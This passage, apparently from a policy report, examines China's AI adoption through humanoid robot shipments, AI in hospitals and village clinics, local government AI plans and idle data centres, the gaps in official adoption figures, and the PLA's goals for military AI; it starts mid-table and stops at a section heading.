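| Smart Analytics Global | All makers worldwide | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | All makers worldwide | More than 22,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | More than 30,000 |
| Zhang Feng's industry group | Chinese makers | More than 40,000 |

Zhang's group did not disclose its counting method, as 廖 points out. Later figures from Counterpoint make the gap look even wider. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted just over 38,000 humanoids worldwide for the first nine months of the year, fewer than Zhang's group claimed for China in six months. But even the lower counts show very fast growth. Counterpoint's total for the first half was almost four times that of a year earlier.

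Company filings are more reliable. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded sales of 5,215, according to its listing prospectus. Counterpoint puts Unitree's total at more than 7,000 in the first half of 2026, behind its Chinese rival AgiBot at about 9,700. UBTECH, which focuses on factory customers, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for about 820 million yuan including services, or roughly 760,000 yuan each.

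Unitree makes robots, but workers in its own factory do about 80 per cent of the assembly by hand, according to Graylin and colleagues. The company makes its own components and is trying to automate assembly, though manual assembly is adequate for current volumes. It expects its costs to fall by about 80 per cent over time.

Relatively few humanoid robots go to factories. IDC (2026), a market research firm, found that more than 85 per cent of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, while manufacturing and logistics had only early pilots. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* still puts entertainment, data production and research at more than 60 per cent of shipments. 杨's (2026) fuller account of the same study, *2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, puts manufacturing at 13 per cent and logistics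 at 5 per cent. On those figures, manufacturers received about 2,900 humanoids in the first half of 2026, a tiny fraction of the number of conventional robots China buys each year.

TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) is more encouraging, reporting that over 70 per cent of humanoids are in industrial and commercial use. The two accounts may differ mainly in their categories, since a robot that greets shoppers or performs at a paid event is arguably in commercial use.

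Some humanoid robots have begun working in factories. AgiBot's G2 robots work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and in March 2026 Galbot announced that its S1 robot had passed acceptance on a line at the battery company CATL. UBTECH's robots have sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial lines. None of these accounts gives the robots' cost per task or compares their speed with human workers' speed.

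Many customers currently buy humanoids specifically to produce training data. In a simple industrial data loop, those data would instead be a by-product of useful work. Leju, another Chinese maker, has supplied robots to several data collection and training centres. This early demand will have been a sensible investment if the data make robots good enough for factories. Otherwise, sales could fall once the centres have enough machines.

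Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, concludes that mass production of humanoid robots has outrun proven demand and that the next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough. More than 200 robotics firms exhibited at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Participants there told Graylin and colleagues that the industry was in "involution", the Chinese term for exhausting competition among too many similar companies. They expected failures and mergers within one to two years.

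The AI + Manufacturing opinions ask officials to prevent this kind of competition. But local leaders have reasons to add to it, because their superiors judge them partly on jobs, business growth and innovation in their area, and a local robot company can help with all three.

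## How is AI being brought into healthcare?

China's medical specialists mostly work in large city hospitals, and county hospitals and village clinics have few. As the population ages, more people need regular care close to home. The State Council's health plan for 2026 to 2030, *国民健康“十五五”规划*, aims to move patients and staff towards local clinics. It limits the size of top-tier hospitals, bars public hospitals from building beyond their approved plans, and directs larger hospitals to offer outpatient appointments to local clinics first.

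The shortage is most serious in villages. *Effect of a comprehensive package based on combined C-reactive protein*, a trial of antibiotic prescribing in 40 clinics in Hubei province, says a clinic usually has one village doctor and one nurse. The doctor has three to five years of vocational training instead of a five-year medical degree, cannot practise outside the village, and often has limited knowledge of the guidelines for treating respiratory infections. Software that suggests a diagnosis could, in principle, help this doctor more than it would help a specialist in Shanghai.

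AI is a small part of the health plan, which is mostly about prevention, staffing, hospital beds and insurance. Caixin's *China Unveils Sweeping Health Care Plan to Curb Mega-Hospitals and Boost AI* (2026) gives AI as much prominence as the hospital limits. One paragraph of the plan calls for "orderly" use of AI and other digital technology in diagnosis, health management, insurance and care for older and disabled people. A line elsewhere in the plan calls for AI throughout the drug industry.

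### The October 2025 opinions

The National Health Commission (2025) and four other agencies signed a set of opinions on AI in healthcare on 20 October 2025, two months after the State Council launched AI+. The opinions list 24 groups of uses and set goals for 2027 and 2030.

| Area | By 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | Wide use of AI to assist diagnosis and treatment | "Basically" full coverage |
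| Hospitals | Wide use of AI in specialists' decisions and in patient services | General use of AI to read scans and support clinical decisions, in hospitals of the second grade and above |
| Data and models | A group of high-quality datasets, specialised models and AI agents | No separate goal |
| Institutions | National bases for testing medical AI | Largely complete standards, and world-leading centres for research and training |

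None of these goals has a numerical target. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025) keeps the qualification on the primary-care goal, translating it as "universal in basic terms". Caixin's *China unveils ambitious plan to weave AI into healthcare system* (2025) omits it and refers to universal adoption. The opinions don't define coverage either, so a clinic might count as covered once it has the software, even if the doctor rarely uses it.

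In outline, the proposals for primary care would give village and township doctors an AI tool that suggests likely diagnoses and other diseases to rule out, checks prescriptions and helps to manage follow-up visits. Clinics would send X-rays, heart traces and laboratory samples to a centre they share with the county hospital, and AI would help staff there to interpret them. If a patient needed a larger hospital, a provincial referral system would weigh the urgency of the case against how busy each department is.

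The National Health Commission also wants rehabilitation robots in every rehabilitation hospital, trials of robots for acupuncture and massage, and AI screening for psychological problems, with a focus on students. Huanqiu's *促进规范人工智能深度融入健康服务* describes a "digital doctor" on a lobby screen at a community clinic in Beijing's Haidian district. It asks a visitor with a headache about stress and sleep, then teaches relaxation exercises.

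The policy also has a commercial purpose. MERICS's *Fusion of AI and healthcare shows China is bullish* argues that large-scale use of AI in drug discovery, diagnosis and medical services will help Chinese companies become global leaders in biopharmaceuticals. The opinions partly support this reading, since they encourage hospitals to be the first customers for new Chinese-made medical devices and to work with drug companies on AI models for finding new medicines.

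### Finding cancer on scans

Some of the most promising results are for AI that reads scans. A model called GRAPE checks for stomach cancer on CT scans taken without contrast dye, including scans ordered for other reasons. *Recent advances, comparative performance, and data requirements of artificial intelligence-assisted technologies*, a review of AI for diagnosing stomach cancer, describes a test on 78,593 consecutive scans from Zhejiang Cancer Hospital and two regional hospitals. In the regional hospitals, GRAPE detected an estimated 89 and 92 per cent of cancers. It correctly cleared 95 per cent of people without cancer in one hospital and 86 per cent in the other.

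Despite these figures, only 24 per cent of the people GRAPE flagged at one regional hospital, and 18 per cent at the other, had stomach cancer. The disease is rare among people who have a CT scan, so even a small error rate among those without it produces more false alarms than correct detections. About a quarter of the cancers were at stage T1 or T2, meaning the tumour had not grown beyond the stomach's muscle layer.

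GRAPE's main promise is earlier diagnosis. When researchers ran the model on old scans of seven patients, it found signs of cancer in scans taken two to ten months before doctors diagnosed it. One patient, aged 45, had been scanned for a lung nodule six months before the diagnosis. Earlier treatment might have helped these patients, but a study of old scans can't show whether it would have.

Research on pancreatic cancer has the same weakness. *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT*, a meta-analysis, covers 15 studies from China, the United States and several other countries, and all 15 used past cases. To find out whether these models save lives, researchers would have to follow patients from the scan onwards and compare hospitals or patients with and without AI.

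### The rush to DeepSeek

Hospitals adopted DeepSeek's language models with much less evidence. The Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University announced the first deployment on 10 February 2025, three weeks after the release of R1. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals and found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals by late June, 37 of them from the first month. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) reports that more than 830 hospitals nationwide had installed DeepSeek by June.

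DeepSeek's models were cheap and open, and hospitals could run them on their own servers. Three neurosurgeons at Peking Union Medical College Hospital stress local deployment because it lets patient data stay inside the hospital (Chang, Xu and Wei, 2025, *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap*). Jiang and colleagues also mention social media and competition as reasons for adoption, since no leading hospital wanted to appear backward.

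Chinese hospitals have adopted AI out of their own enthusiasm, without a central order. In November 2024 the National Health Commission and two other agencies published a list of 84 possible uses, but only as a reference guide. Foreign readers could have been misled by the publication Gradient Flow, which wrote that the commission had required all tertiary hospitals, the top grade, to adopt AI by 2025. Wang and Zhou found no basis for that claim.

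Of the 58 deployments, 35 were meant to help with diagnosis and 23 with choosing treatments, while about half helped with medical notes or appointments. Only 21 of the hospitals' announcements mentioned an assessment before deployment, and 13 gave any results. None explained which cases the hospital had used or how it had calculated accuracy. Hospitals may have run tests they didn't publish, but Jiang and colleagues think most had too little time for a full assessment.

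Hospitals reported that DeepSeek was right in 90 to 100 per cent of diagnoses. Published studies that checked it against known answers found accuracy of 62 to 89 per cent. The two ranges come from different cases, so the gap doesn't prove that hospitals exaggerated, but it is a reason to distrust figures reported without a method. By then, Zeng and colleagues had asked in the title of a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA* whether adoption was "too fast, too soon?"

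A more realistic test uses the records of actual patients. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, collected records from ten Chinese hospitals, removed the diagnoses from the admission notes, and asked seven AI models to diagnose 47 of the patients. DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed 30 correctly (64 per cent) and tied for first place with a reasoning version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It was much better at extracting facts from discharge summaries, which it did with 98 per cent accuracy.

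The test used only 47 cases, so R1's true accuracy on similar records could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 76 per cent. Yang and colleagues tested the models in February and March 2025, so their results are better evidence about the models hospitals were installing that spring than about current ones. Nine of the ten hospitals were tertiary hospitals, where a specialist can catch a mistake more easily than a village doctor could.

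A trial in Kenya is a useful comparison for China's primary-care goal. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's basic care, to work with or without a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with AI, but the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers found no safety problem and concluded that any benefit was probably modest. Chinese clinics have different staff and patients, but the result is a reason not to assume that a capable model will automatically improve care where doctors are scarce.

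### Access to patient data

Some observers think China's greatest advantage in medical AI is its data. At Shanghai's AI conference in July 2026, one company told Alvin Graylin that it had free access to data on roughly 300 million patients a year, including complete patient records and covering more than 4,000 types of test. In an account written with colleagues, Graylin says that neither the United States nor the European Union has a comparable system, and that export controls can't affect this advantage.

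The president of Shanghai's Ruijin Hospital presented data at the conference from a study that followed 150,000 people for 15 years. One model predicted major heart problems over ten years with an AUC of about 0.78. Another used 25 proteins to predict death within ten years, with an AUC of about 0.90.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks people by risk. If researchers randomly pick one person who later had a major heart problem and one who did not, a model with an AUC of 0.78 has a 78 per cent chance of giving the first person the higher risk score. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

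An AUC of 0.78 or 0.90 does not mean that a model is right about 78 or 90 per cent of patients. GRAPE had an AUC of 0.927 in tests at outside hospitals, yet most of its alarms in the regional hospitals were false. Death is also partly easy to predict, because older people are more likely to die. The Ruijin result would be more impressive if the proteins clearly outperformed a simple model based on age, sex and smoking.

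The 300 million records cover far more people than the Ruijin study, but the study tracks what happens to each participant over time. Hospitals create routine records for treatment and billing, and a patient's history may be scattered across several institutions. The claim about 300 million patients also comes from a single company that Graylin does not name.

Ran Guo, another contributor to the same account, is more cautious. At conferences in Beijing and Shanghai, Guo heard about incompatible data formats and reluctance to share data, obstacles that manufacturers also face. One proposed solution is the "trusted data space", a secure site where companies can train a model on each other's data and take the model away without seeing the original records. Guo visited one in Shanghai and found that companies hesitated to put their most valuable data there.

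The National Health Commission wants to solve part of this problem by linking every public and private health institution to a common platform and building a national data centre. Each person's identity card number would connect their records. This would make it much easier to follow a patient from a village clinic to a city hospital, but it would make a leak more damaging. The commission promises to set rules on who may use clinical data and to list prohibited uses. Keeping DeepSeek on a hospital's own servers reduces the risk of exposing records to an outside company, but patients may not have agreed to let AI process them.

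### Who is responsible

Chinese rules treat medical AI as an assistant and require a qualified doctor to make the final diagnosis. Wang and Zhou conclude that if a hospital runs its own copy of DeepSeek and a misdiagnosis harms a patient, the hospital and doctor are more likely to be liable than the developer. The developer could still face a product liability claim over a defective design. Wang and Zhou propose judging doctors by what a reasonable doctor would have done with the AI's advice.

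Courts have yet to settle these questions. Wang and Zhou searched China's public database of judgments and found no malpractice dispute over medical AI software. They also found accounts of invented disputes. One story described a Beijing trial in March 2025 that never took place, and included the name of the court, a claim for 3 million yuan and the arguments of the hospital, the developer and the doctor.

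The rules on prescriptions are stricter. In February 2025 the medical insurance bureau of Hunan province banned AI from automatically generating prescriptions, in a notice about pharmacies that accept public insurance. A 2022 national rule had already prohibited the practice in online medicine. AI may still check prescriptions written by doctors, and the October 2025 opinions encourage this.

Regulators paid less attention to hospitals that install general-purpose models. Jiang and colleagues point out that China's 2023 rules for generative AI mainly cover the companies that provide it and give hospitals few direct duties to test it or monitor its mistakes. The October 2025 opinions call for risk categories, evaluation of medical models and continuous monitoring, but they came eight months after the first DeepSeek deployment and leave the detailed standards for later.

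### Who pays

Money may limit medical AI more than regulation does. Guo spoke with five people from hospitals, device makers and health-data companies, and heard that AI can save money but brings hospitals little new income. Public health insurance often ends up paying, and AI companies can no longer expect it to create a separate payment category for them. They have to show that their products reduce its total costs, for example by preventing missed diagnoses or unnecessary procedures.

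The way hospitals pay for technology favours narrow AI products. A company that sells software for reading scans can build it into a scanner, which hospitals already have a way to pay for. One developer sold imaging AI to Philips on this basis. A general medical model that lets a doctor see more patients has no obvious buyer, even if it is more capable.

The payment system is better evidence of the state's priorities than the 24 groups of uses, because it determines which uses can survive without subsidies. It rewards AI for making care cheaper and more accurate, and gives companies little reason to build the most advanced models. It also fits poorly with the goal for 2030, because village clinics have few scanners or expensive procedures to which companies can attach their software. The National Health Commission asks local governments to develop pricing and payment policies and to spend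 more, but it doesn't say how much or offer a new source of funding.

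## How do provinces and cities carry out the plans, and how far has adoption gone?

National ministries set goals for AI and leave much of the cost to provinces and cities, as the National Health Commission did with AI for village clinics. Local governments have mostly been enthusiastic, using the land, subsidies and investment funds they control to attract AI companies, pay for trials and build data centres. Some of this spending has given firms access to AI they could not have built themselves, but some has gone into computing centres with few customers. Official adoption rates do little to show which outcome is more common.

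### Why local officials respond to a national slogan

According to Graylin and colleagues, superiors judge regional leaders on social stability, jobs, innovation, and growth in business and the tax base. AI for policing and handling complaints might help with stability, and a successful AI company might help with the other goals. A mayor therefore has good reasons to support AI even without a view on AGI.

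Local governments offer companies office space, faster logistics, and some computing and telecoms capacity. They also offer access to city and provincial leaders, which is often described as the most valuable help. In return, many local governments want shares in start-ups, as does the central government. Firms that plan to expand abroad often resist, because having a state shareholder can hurt them in foreign markets.

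Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for AI and computing powered by clean electricity, according to 廉 (2026) in a newspaper of the National Bureau of Statistics. This includes 50 million yuan for compute vouchers and 20 million for AI model vouchers. A separate fund of 3 billion yuan invests in the wider information technology industry.

A compute voucher pays part of a company's bill for renting computing time, which makes AI cheaper for the company and brings business to a data centre. Terms vary widely, and *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, finds that Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer better terms than poorer places in western China. Vouchers can therefore draw AI companies towards cities that already have many.

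### Four local versions of AI+

Chongqing, a municipality in the southwest, published one of the most detailed local plans in July 2026. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) concentrates on smart cars and running a very large city. Officials want AI to manage traffic, predict floods and find ageing underground pipes. They also want it to sort petitions from the public and assess the risks posed by "key individuals", a term for people the authorities watch closely. By 2030 they plan to have 50 AI "future factories", as well as 50 AI-equipped schools, 30 hospitals and 15 nursing homes.

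Only two of the 13 indicators in Chongqing's plan are binding, and both concern content. Illegal information may make up no more than 5 per cent of training data, and at least 90 per cent of what models generate must pass inspection. The targets for spreading AI are not binding. The city also supports an institute for general AI that researches systems able to learn independently and work across many fields. The city lists more familiar government uses for this research, such as emergency response, healthcare, teaching and transport.

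Guangdong, the southern province that includes Shenzhen, is building on its electronics industry. In April 2025 the province's AI and robotics office published a list of 30 types of use for AI, ten of them in manufacturing. Electronics is listed first. One suggestion is a model that learns how the mix of materials and the machine settings affect a component's performance, then adjusts the settings during production. The office asked other departments to open up places where companies could test such uses, and to match suppliers with customers. This is cheaper than building a data centre, and it helps suppliers find a first customer, which subsidies don't do.

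Hefei, in the eastern province of Anhui, specialises in speech technology and is home to the AI company iFlytek. The city spent 2.167 billion yuan on AI between 2021 and 2025, according to a National Bureau of Statistics survey team in Hefei. Its AI has spread from speech into other products. A national speech technology centre runs an AI inspection station that has checked more than 3 million home appliances, and carmakers have worked with iFlytek's model on more than 1,500 types of vehicle.

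Hohhot sells computing power. Its data centres have a capacity of about 125 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second). Much of its business has to come from customers far away, whereas Guangdong and Hefei started with industries that had a use for AI. Chongqing has 30 EFLOPS that it can assign to users and aims to have 150 by 2030.

### The national pilot bases

The central government is also trying to spread the work around the country. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that China has set up more than 30 national AI application pilot bases. The Chinese term for this kind of pilot, *zhongshi* (中试), comes from manufacturing, where it means the trial production between a laboratory result and mass production. The bases are supposed to fill the same gap for AI, in roughly four steps:

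1. A company or public agency offers a real task for testing.
2. The base provides shared computing power, models and data, which a small firm might not be able to afford.
3. Developers build a solution and check whether it works.
4. The base turns a successful solution into a standard or a package that others can copy.

In Jinan, the capital of Shandong province, the industrial internet company Inspur Yunzhou is building a base for industrial software that covers product design, production control and business management. The company plans 20 demonstration projects. The base's technical lead wants Chinese software to go from "usable" to "easy to use and intelligent". That would support self-reliance as well as adoption, since factories would have less reason to buy foreign programs.

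Chongqing's national base focuses on human resources. Developers there are to work on recruitment, matching people to jobs and assistants for headhunters. The city hopes to add bases of its own for medical insurance, public safety, river shipping and robots.

China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that the planning agency, the NDRC, will keep building bases in manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare. The idea is sensible because one good base could save dozens of cities from solving the same problem separately, but there is little evidence yet that it works. Neither China Daily nor Xinhua reports how many companies have used the bases or what share of trials led to a purchase. A company that runs a base may also favor solutions that use its own products.

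### Too many of the same projects

The incentives that make local officials act quickly also make them copy each other. Xi Jinping complained about this at a meeting on urban development in July 2025. He said new projects were always in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025), citing the *People's Daily*, reports that he then asked whether all provinces should be developing these industries.

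A year later, Chongqing's AI plan covered all three. The city has more reason than most to pursue them, because it already makes a lot of cars. But its officials named 14 districts and development zones to build clusters of companies in robotics and other embodied AI, and 12 to do the same in smart cars. If all of them try, the problem Xi described could arise within Chongqing itself.

Smaller cities have joined in too. Jiujiang, on the Yangtze in Jiangxi province, subsidises computing and electricity and has its own AI computing centre. 张 and 徐 (2026) report that the city set up a 2 billion yuan industrial fund that prioritises power and computing infrastructure, and has paid out more than half of it. Jiujiang's main selling point is plentiful, reliable electricity. Hohhot makes a similar offer, as does Wenzhou, on the east coast, which wants to move from selling electricity to selling tokens,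 the units of text that AI models process.

The central government has encouraged linking electricity and AI. Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) argues that Beijing appears to want data centres to absorb surplus wind and solar power. This gives China a reason unrelated to AGI to build computing capacity, which foreign analysts could easily miss if they treat every new data centre as part of a race. However, idle data centres use little electricity, so the policy works only if customers use them.

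### Idle data centres

In many places, data centres were underused. In the best-sourced account, a Reuters investigation published by Malay Mail (2025) among others, four sources said that data centres were using only about 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity. State investment in them had risen from over 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to procurement documents. Some local governments and other backers had cancelled more than 100 projects in the 18 months before the July 2025 report, compared with 11 in 2023.

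A project manager at a server supplier told Reuters that investors and local governments tended to build data centres without considering demand, because they expected government bodies and state-owned firms to buy the computing power. The centres were also often poorly located. A 2022 programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" planned for western regions with cheap energy to serve eastern cities, but many western centres still could not respond within the target of 20 milliseconds, which matters for uses such as financial trading. Different centres also use different chips, which makes them hard to combine into one service.

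Other estimates of idle capacity look more dramatic but measure different things. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* repeats a claim from Chinese sources that up to 80 per cent of new capacity was unused. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a research centre under the NDRC, which found that privately held servers used less than 5 per cent of their processing capacity. That figure covers ordinary processors, which run websites and office systems, so it shows little about AI chips.

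Even for AI chips, "utilisation" has at least two meanings: the share of chips that customers have rented, and the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a customer gets while training a model. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, said in a November 2025 study that 40 to 50 per cent is a fairly excellent result on the second measure. A centre that had rented out 80 per cent of its chips, with each running at half its theoretical speed, could truthfully report 80 per cent utilisation, or 40 per cent if it counted how much of all its chips' combined theoretical speed was in use.

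CAICT found big differences between centres and said that those led by local governments and state-owned companies in particular needed to improve. It advised governments to prevent a rush into the industry and low-quality duplication. Some local centres do seem busy. Ningbo's has reported usage above 80 per cent since it opened in 2023, and Hangzhou's has served more than 500 local companies and universities, partly by helping them to adapt existing models. CAICT chose both as success stories, so they are not typical.

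Chinese AI developers complain of a shortage of computing power even though many data centres stand idle. CAICT estimates that training a large general-purpose model takes a cluster of at least ten thousand high-end chips, while a small local centre can only adapt such a model or run it for users. A developer in Beijing therefore gains little from a few hundred older chips in a distant province. China's total idle capacity overstates the computing power available for building frontier models.

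The central government has tightened its rules on data centres. In 2025 the NDRC began a national assessment of them and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. It also planned to require evidence of future customers before approving new projects. According to The Strategist, data centres must now use at least 60 per cent of their capacity, and cities whose centres use less than half may not build new large ones. Officials hope to connect public computing centres nationwide by 2028 so that customers can use spare capacity elsewhere.

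These figures may already be out of date. China had 788 EFLOPS of AI computing power in June 2025, according to CAICT. Xinhua's Korean-language article *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인* (2026) put the total at 2,185 EFLOPS by August 2026, though the two counts may not use the same method. Demand for AI has also grown, so the old utilisation rate could now be too low or too high. A commentary in Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news outlet, notes that earlier technology booms also left behind infrastructure that later proved useful, and suggests cloud computing and video games as possible uses. However, AI chips age quickly, so a centre that goes several years without customers may have little of value left except its building and power supply.

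### What the adoption rates count

The NDRC claims that AI penetration in key industries has passed 80 per cent, but the industry ministry's figures are much lower, probably because officials counted different things. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, said that more than 30 per cent of large industrial enterprises had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to RTHK's *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026). In August Xinhua gave the same figure for manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan.

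| Official figure | What it covers | What readers would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80 per cent (NDRC, late 2026) | "Key industries" | Which industries, and whether the rate counts firms, output or something else |
| Over 30 per cent (August 2026) | Manufacturers with revenue of at least 20 million yuan | How much each one uses AI, and what smaller firms do |
| Over 70 per cent (August 2026) | Areas of work in leading smart factories | What happens in ordinary factories |
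| 90 per cent by 2030 (Chongqing's goal) | New AI devices, agents and similar applications | The current rate and the unit of counting |

Penetration rates can differ widely depending on whether they measure firms, tasks or output. In a hypothetical city of 100 firms with the same number of tasks each, if 80 firms use AI in a fifth of their tasks, penetration is 80 per cent by firm but only 16 per cent by task. If instead only the 30 largest firms use AI, and they produce 80 per cent of the city's output, penetration is 30 per cent by firm and 80 per cent by output. The NDRC and the industry ministry could therefore both be right, but the NDRC would have to publish its method before anyone could check.

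The figure for smart factories is high partly because it covers China's leaders in automation, which are likely to use AI heavily. The 30 per cent figure is more useful because it covers a clearly defined group of firms, though it too may include firms that use AI only in the office.

Chongqing copies the State Council's 90 per cent target for devices and agents but enters only a dash for the 2025 level. The city has not finished its system for monitoring AI indicators, so officials could later choose an easy definition of the target and still report success. They have an incentive to do so because the results reflect on their own performance.

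### Evidence of deeper use

Surveys that ask about results are more informative. The statistics bureau's team in Hefei surveyed 200 manufacturers of different sizes, and 44 per cent said that AI had reduced their costs, by 7.1 per cent on average. A third had AI innovations of their own. These results are good if accurate, but firms reported the savings themselves, and the team doesn't explain which costs they included. Hefei is one of China's strongest AI cities, but even after more than 2 billion yuan of public spending, over half of the manufacturers did not report a saving.

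Another team from the bureau surveyed healthcare in Qingdao, a port city in Shandong, and found that half the medical institutions it asked had introduced AI. The team doesn't say how many it asked, and its percentages for institutions could all have come from a sample of ten. The city's own usage data are more convincing evidence of adoption. Its AI assistant for local clinics has served 3,539 doctors and helped with more than 4.46 million diagnoses, or about 1,260 per doctor. These figures don't show whether the software improved diagnoses.

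Both teams work for the government, but the bureau does not run the AI programme. Comparable figures for other countries are scarce. The closest to a direct comparison with the United States is an estimate, cited by Kendra Schaefer in DigiChina's forum, that Chinese organisations use shared cloud services about half as much as American ones. Companies without cloud services usually find it harder to try large AI models, but a factory can run a small inspection model on its own computer, so the gap in AI use may be narrower than the gap in cloud use. A fair comparison of AI adoption would require asking firms of the same size in both countries the same question.

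Data on who uses AI computing power also suggest that adoption in industry is far from complete. CAICT cites a market research estimate that internet companies account for 53 per cent of use, service industries for 18 per cent, government for 9 per cent, and manufacturing and education for 4 per cent each. Factories need less computing power than chatbots do, so manufacturing's share understates its use of AI, but such a low figure still casts doubt on the idea that AI is already used across most of Chinese industry.

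Revenue is another test, because customers who pay for AI presumably find it useful. China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to an estimate in the statistics bureau's newspaper. That is three times the goal for 2025 in the State Council's 2017 plan, and already above the plan's goal for 2030. But an industry-wide total is weak evidence of how much users benefit. Graylin found that text models and general assistants earn little inside China, and that AI developers increasingly depend on foreign customers. Video generation is the main exception. Low prices and free open-weight models partly explain the low domestic revenue, since a company can use AI heavily and pay its developer nothing.

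Some Chinese experts are openly cautious about the pace of adoption. Zhu Keli of the China Institute of New Economy told Xinhua that many earlier applications had never got beyond sample projects. He expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first, because they have clear problems to solve and can measure the benefits. In education, healthcare and public administration, he warned against following the trend and putting concepts ahead of results.

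Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, told China Daily that the main obstacles to using AI in manufacturing are factories' need for very reliable systems and good data, the differences between their production processes, and the cost of adapting AI to each one, rather than the limits of AI models. He also expects AI's short-term contribution to economic growth to depend on investment in computing infrastructure. If so, local officials who need growth soon will still have a reason to build data centres, even where few firms are ready to use them.

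## What does the Chinese military want from AI?

Like factories and village clinics, the Chinese military wants AI partly because it collects more data than its staff can use and doubts the skills of many of the people who must act on that data. It also has the United States in mind as a rival, and much of what it asks for would help it find, understand and disrupt US forces.

### From networks to intelligentized warfare

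The People's Liberation Army (PLA) divides its modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization means modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization means linking them through networks so they can share data. Intelligentization adds AI. At the 2017 Party Congress, Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentization. Chinese writers use the term "intelligentized warfare" for warfare in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons.

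People do less of the interpretation in the third stage than in the second. Suppose a drone photographs a ship. In a networked force, the image reaches headquarters within seconds, but an officer still has to identify the ship, check other reports and decide what to do. In an intelligentized force, software would combine the reports, identify the ship and suggest responses.

*China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), connects this aim to "system destruction warfare". In this theory, the PLA wins by paralysing an enemy's communications, sensors and command systems, and AI would help find the weak points.

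The 15th Five-Year Plan prioritises unmanned, intelligent combat systems and defences against them, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). It also calls for faster transfer of civilian technology to the military and for common civilian and military standards. Nishanth P, in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, adds networked information infrastructure to the list, which suggests that the second stage is unfinished.

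Xi also combined the two stages at a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026. Varma (2026) reports in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* that Xi asked the PLA to make more use of unmanned intelligent technology, develop its network information systems and "gradually build an intelligent military system". The word "gradually" suggests that he does not want a crash programme.

In 2024 the PLA was still working out its theory and operational concepts for intelligentized warfare, according to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*.

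### The main uses

For intelligence analysis, PLA units want AI to translate foreign documents and broadcasts, sort satellite images and merge data from different sensors. Many requests concern ships and submarines. US submarines tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones and could be important in a war over Taiwan. PLA units also request software to predict unrest and political tension from news and social media.

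Like many armed forces, the PLA wants AI to support decisions. Its particular reason is that it lacks confidence in its own officers' judgement. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for tools that would help commanders allocate resources, set objectives and plan responses to world events. They caution that relying too much on such tools could make miscalculation more likely, for example if software misread a signal Washington meant as a warning.

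Unmanned systems are the most visible use. They were central to Beijing's military parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, and the PLA has requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. These systems may be less independent than they look. The Department of War examined the AI features that Chinese firms advertised in 2024, including at the Zhuhai air show, and judged them either aspirational or modest. The unmanned systems generally still needed people to steer them, program fixed targets in advance or give a lot of other input.

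AI could also make up for a shortage of staff in influence operations. Chinese military researchers have complained that the PLA has too few people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing content for foreign audiences, according to an earlier Pentagon report quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). The PLA has asked for systems that make deepfakes and systems that detect them. Taiwan is a main target of China's influence campaigns.

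Other uses are more routine, such as managing supplies, predicting when equipment will need repair and protecting computer networks. Some seem aimed at the PLA's own personnel. One unit wanted a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, and another wanted to search phone payment records for signs of gambling.

### What procurement records show

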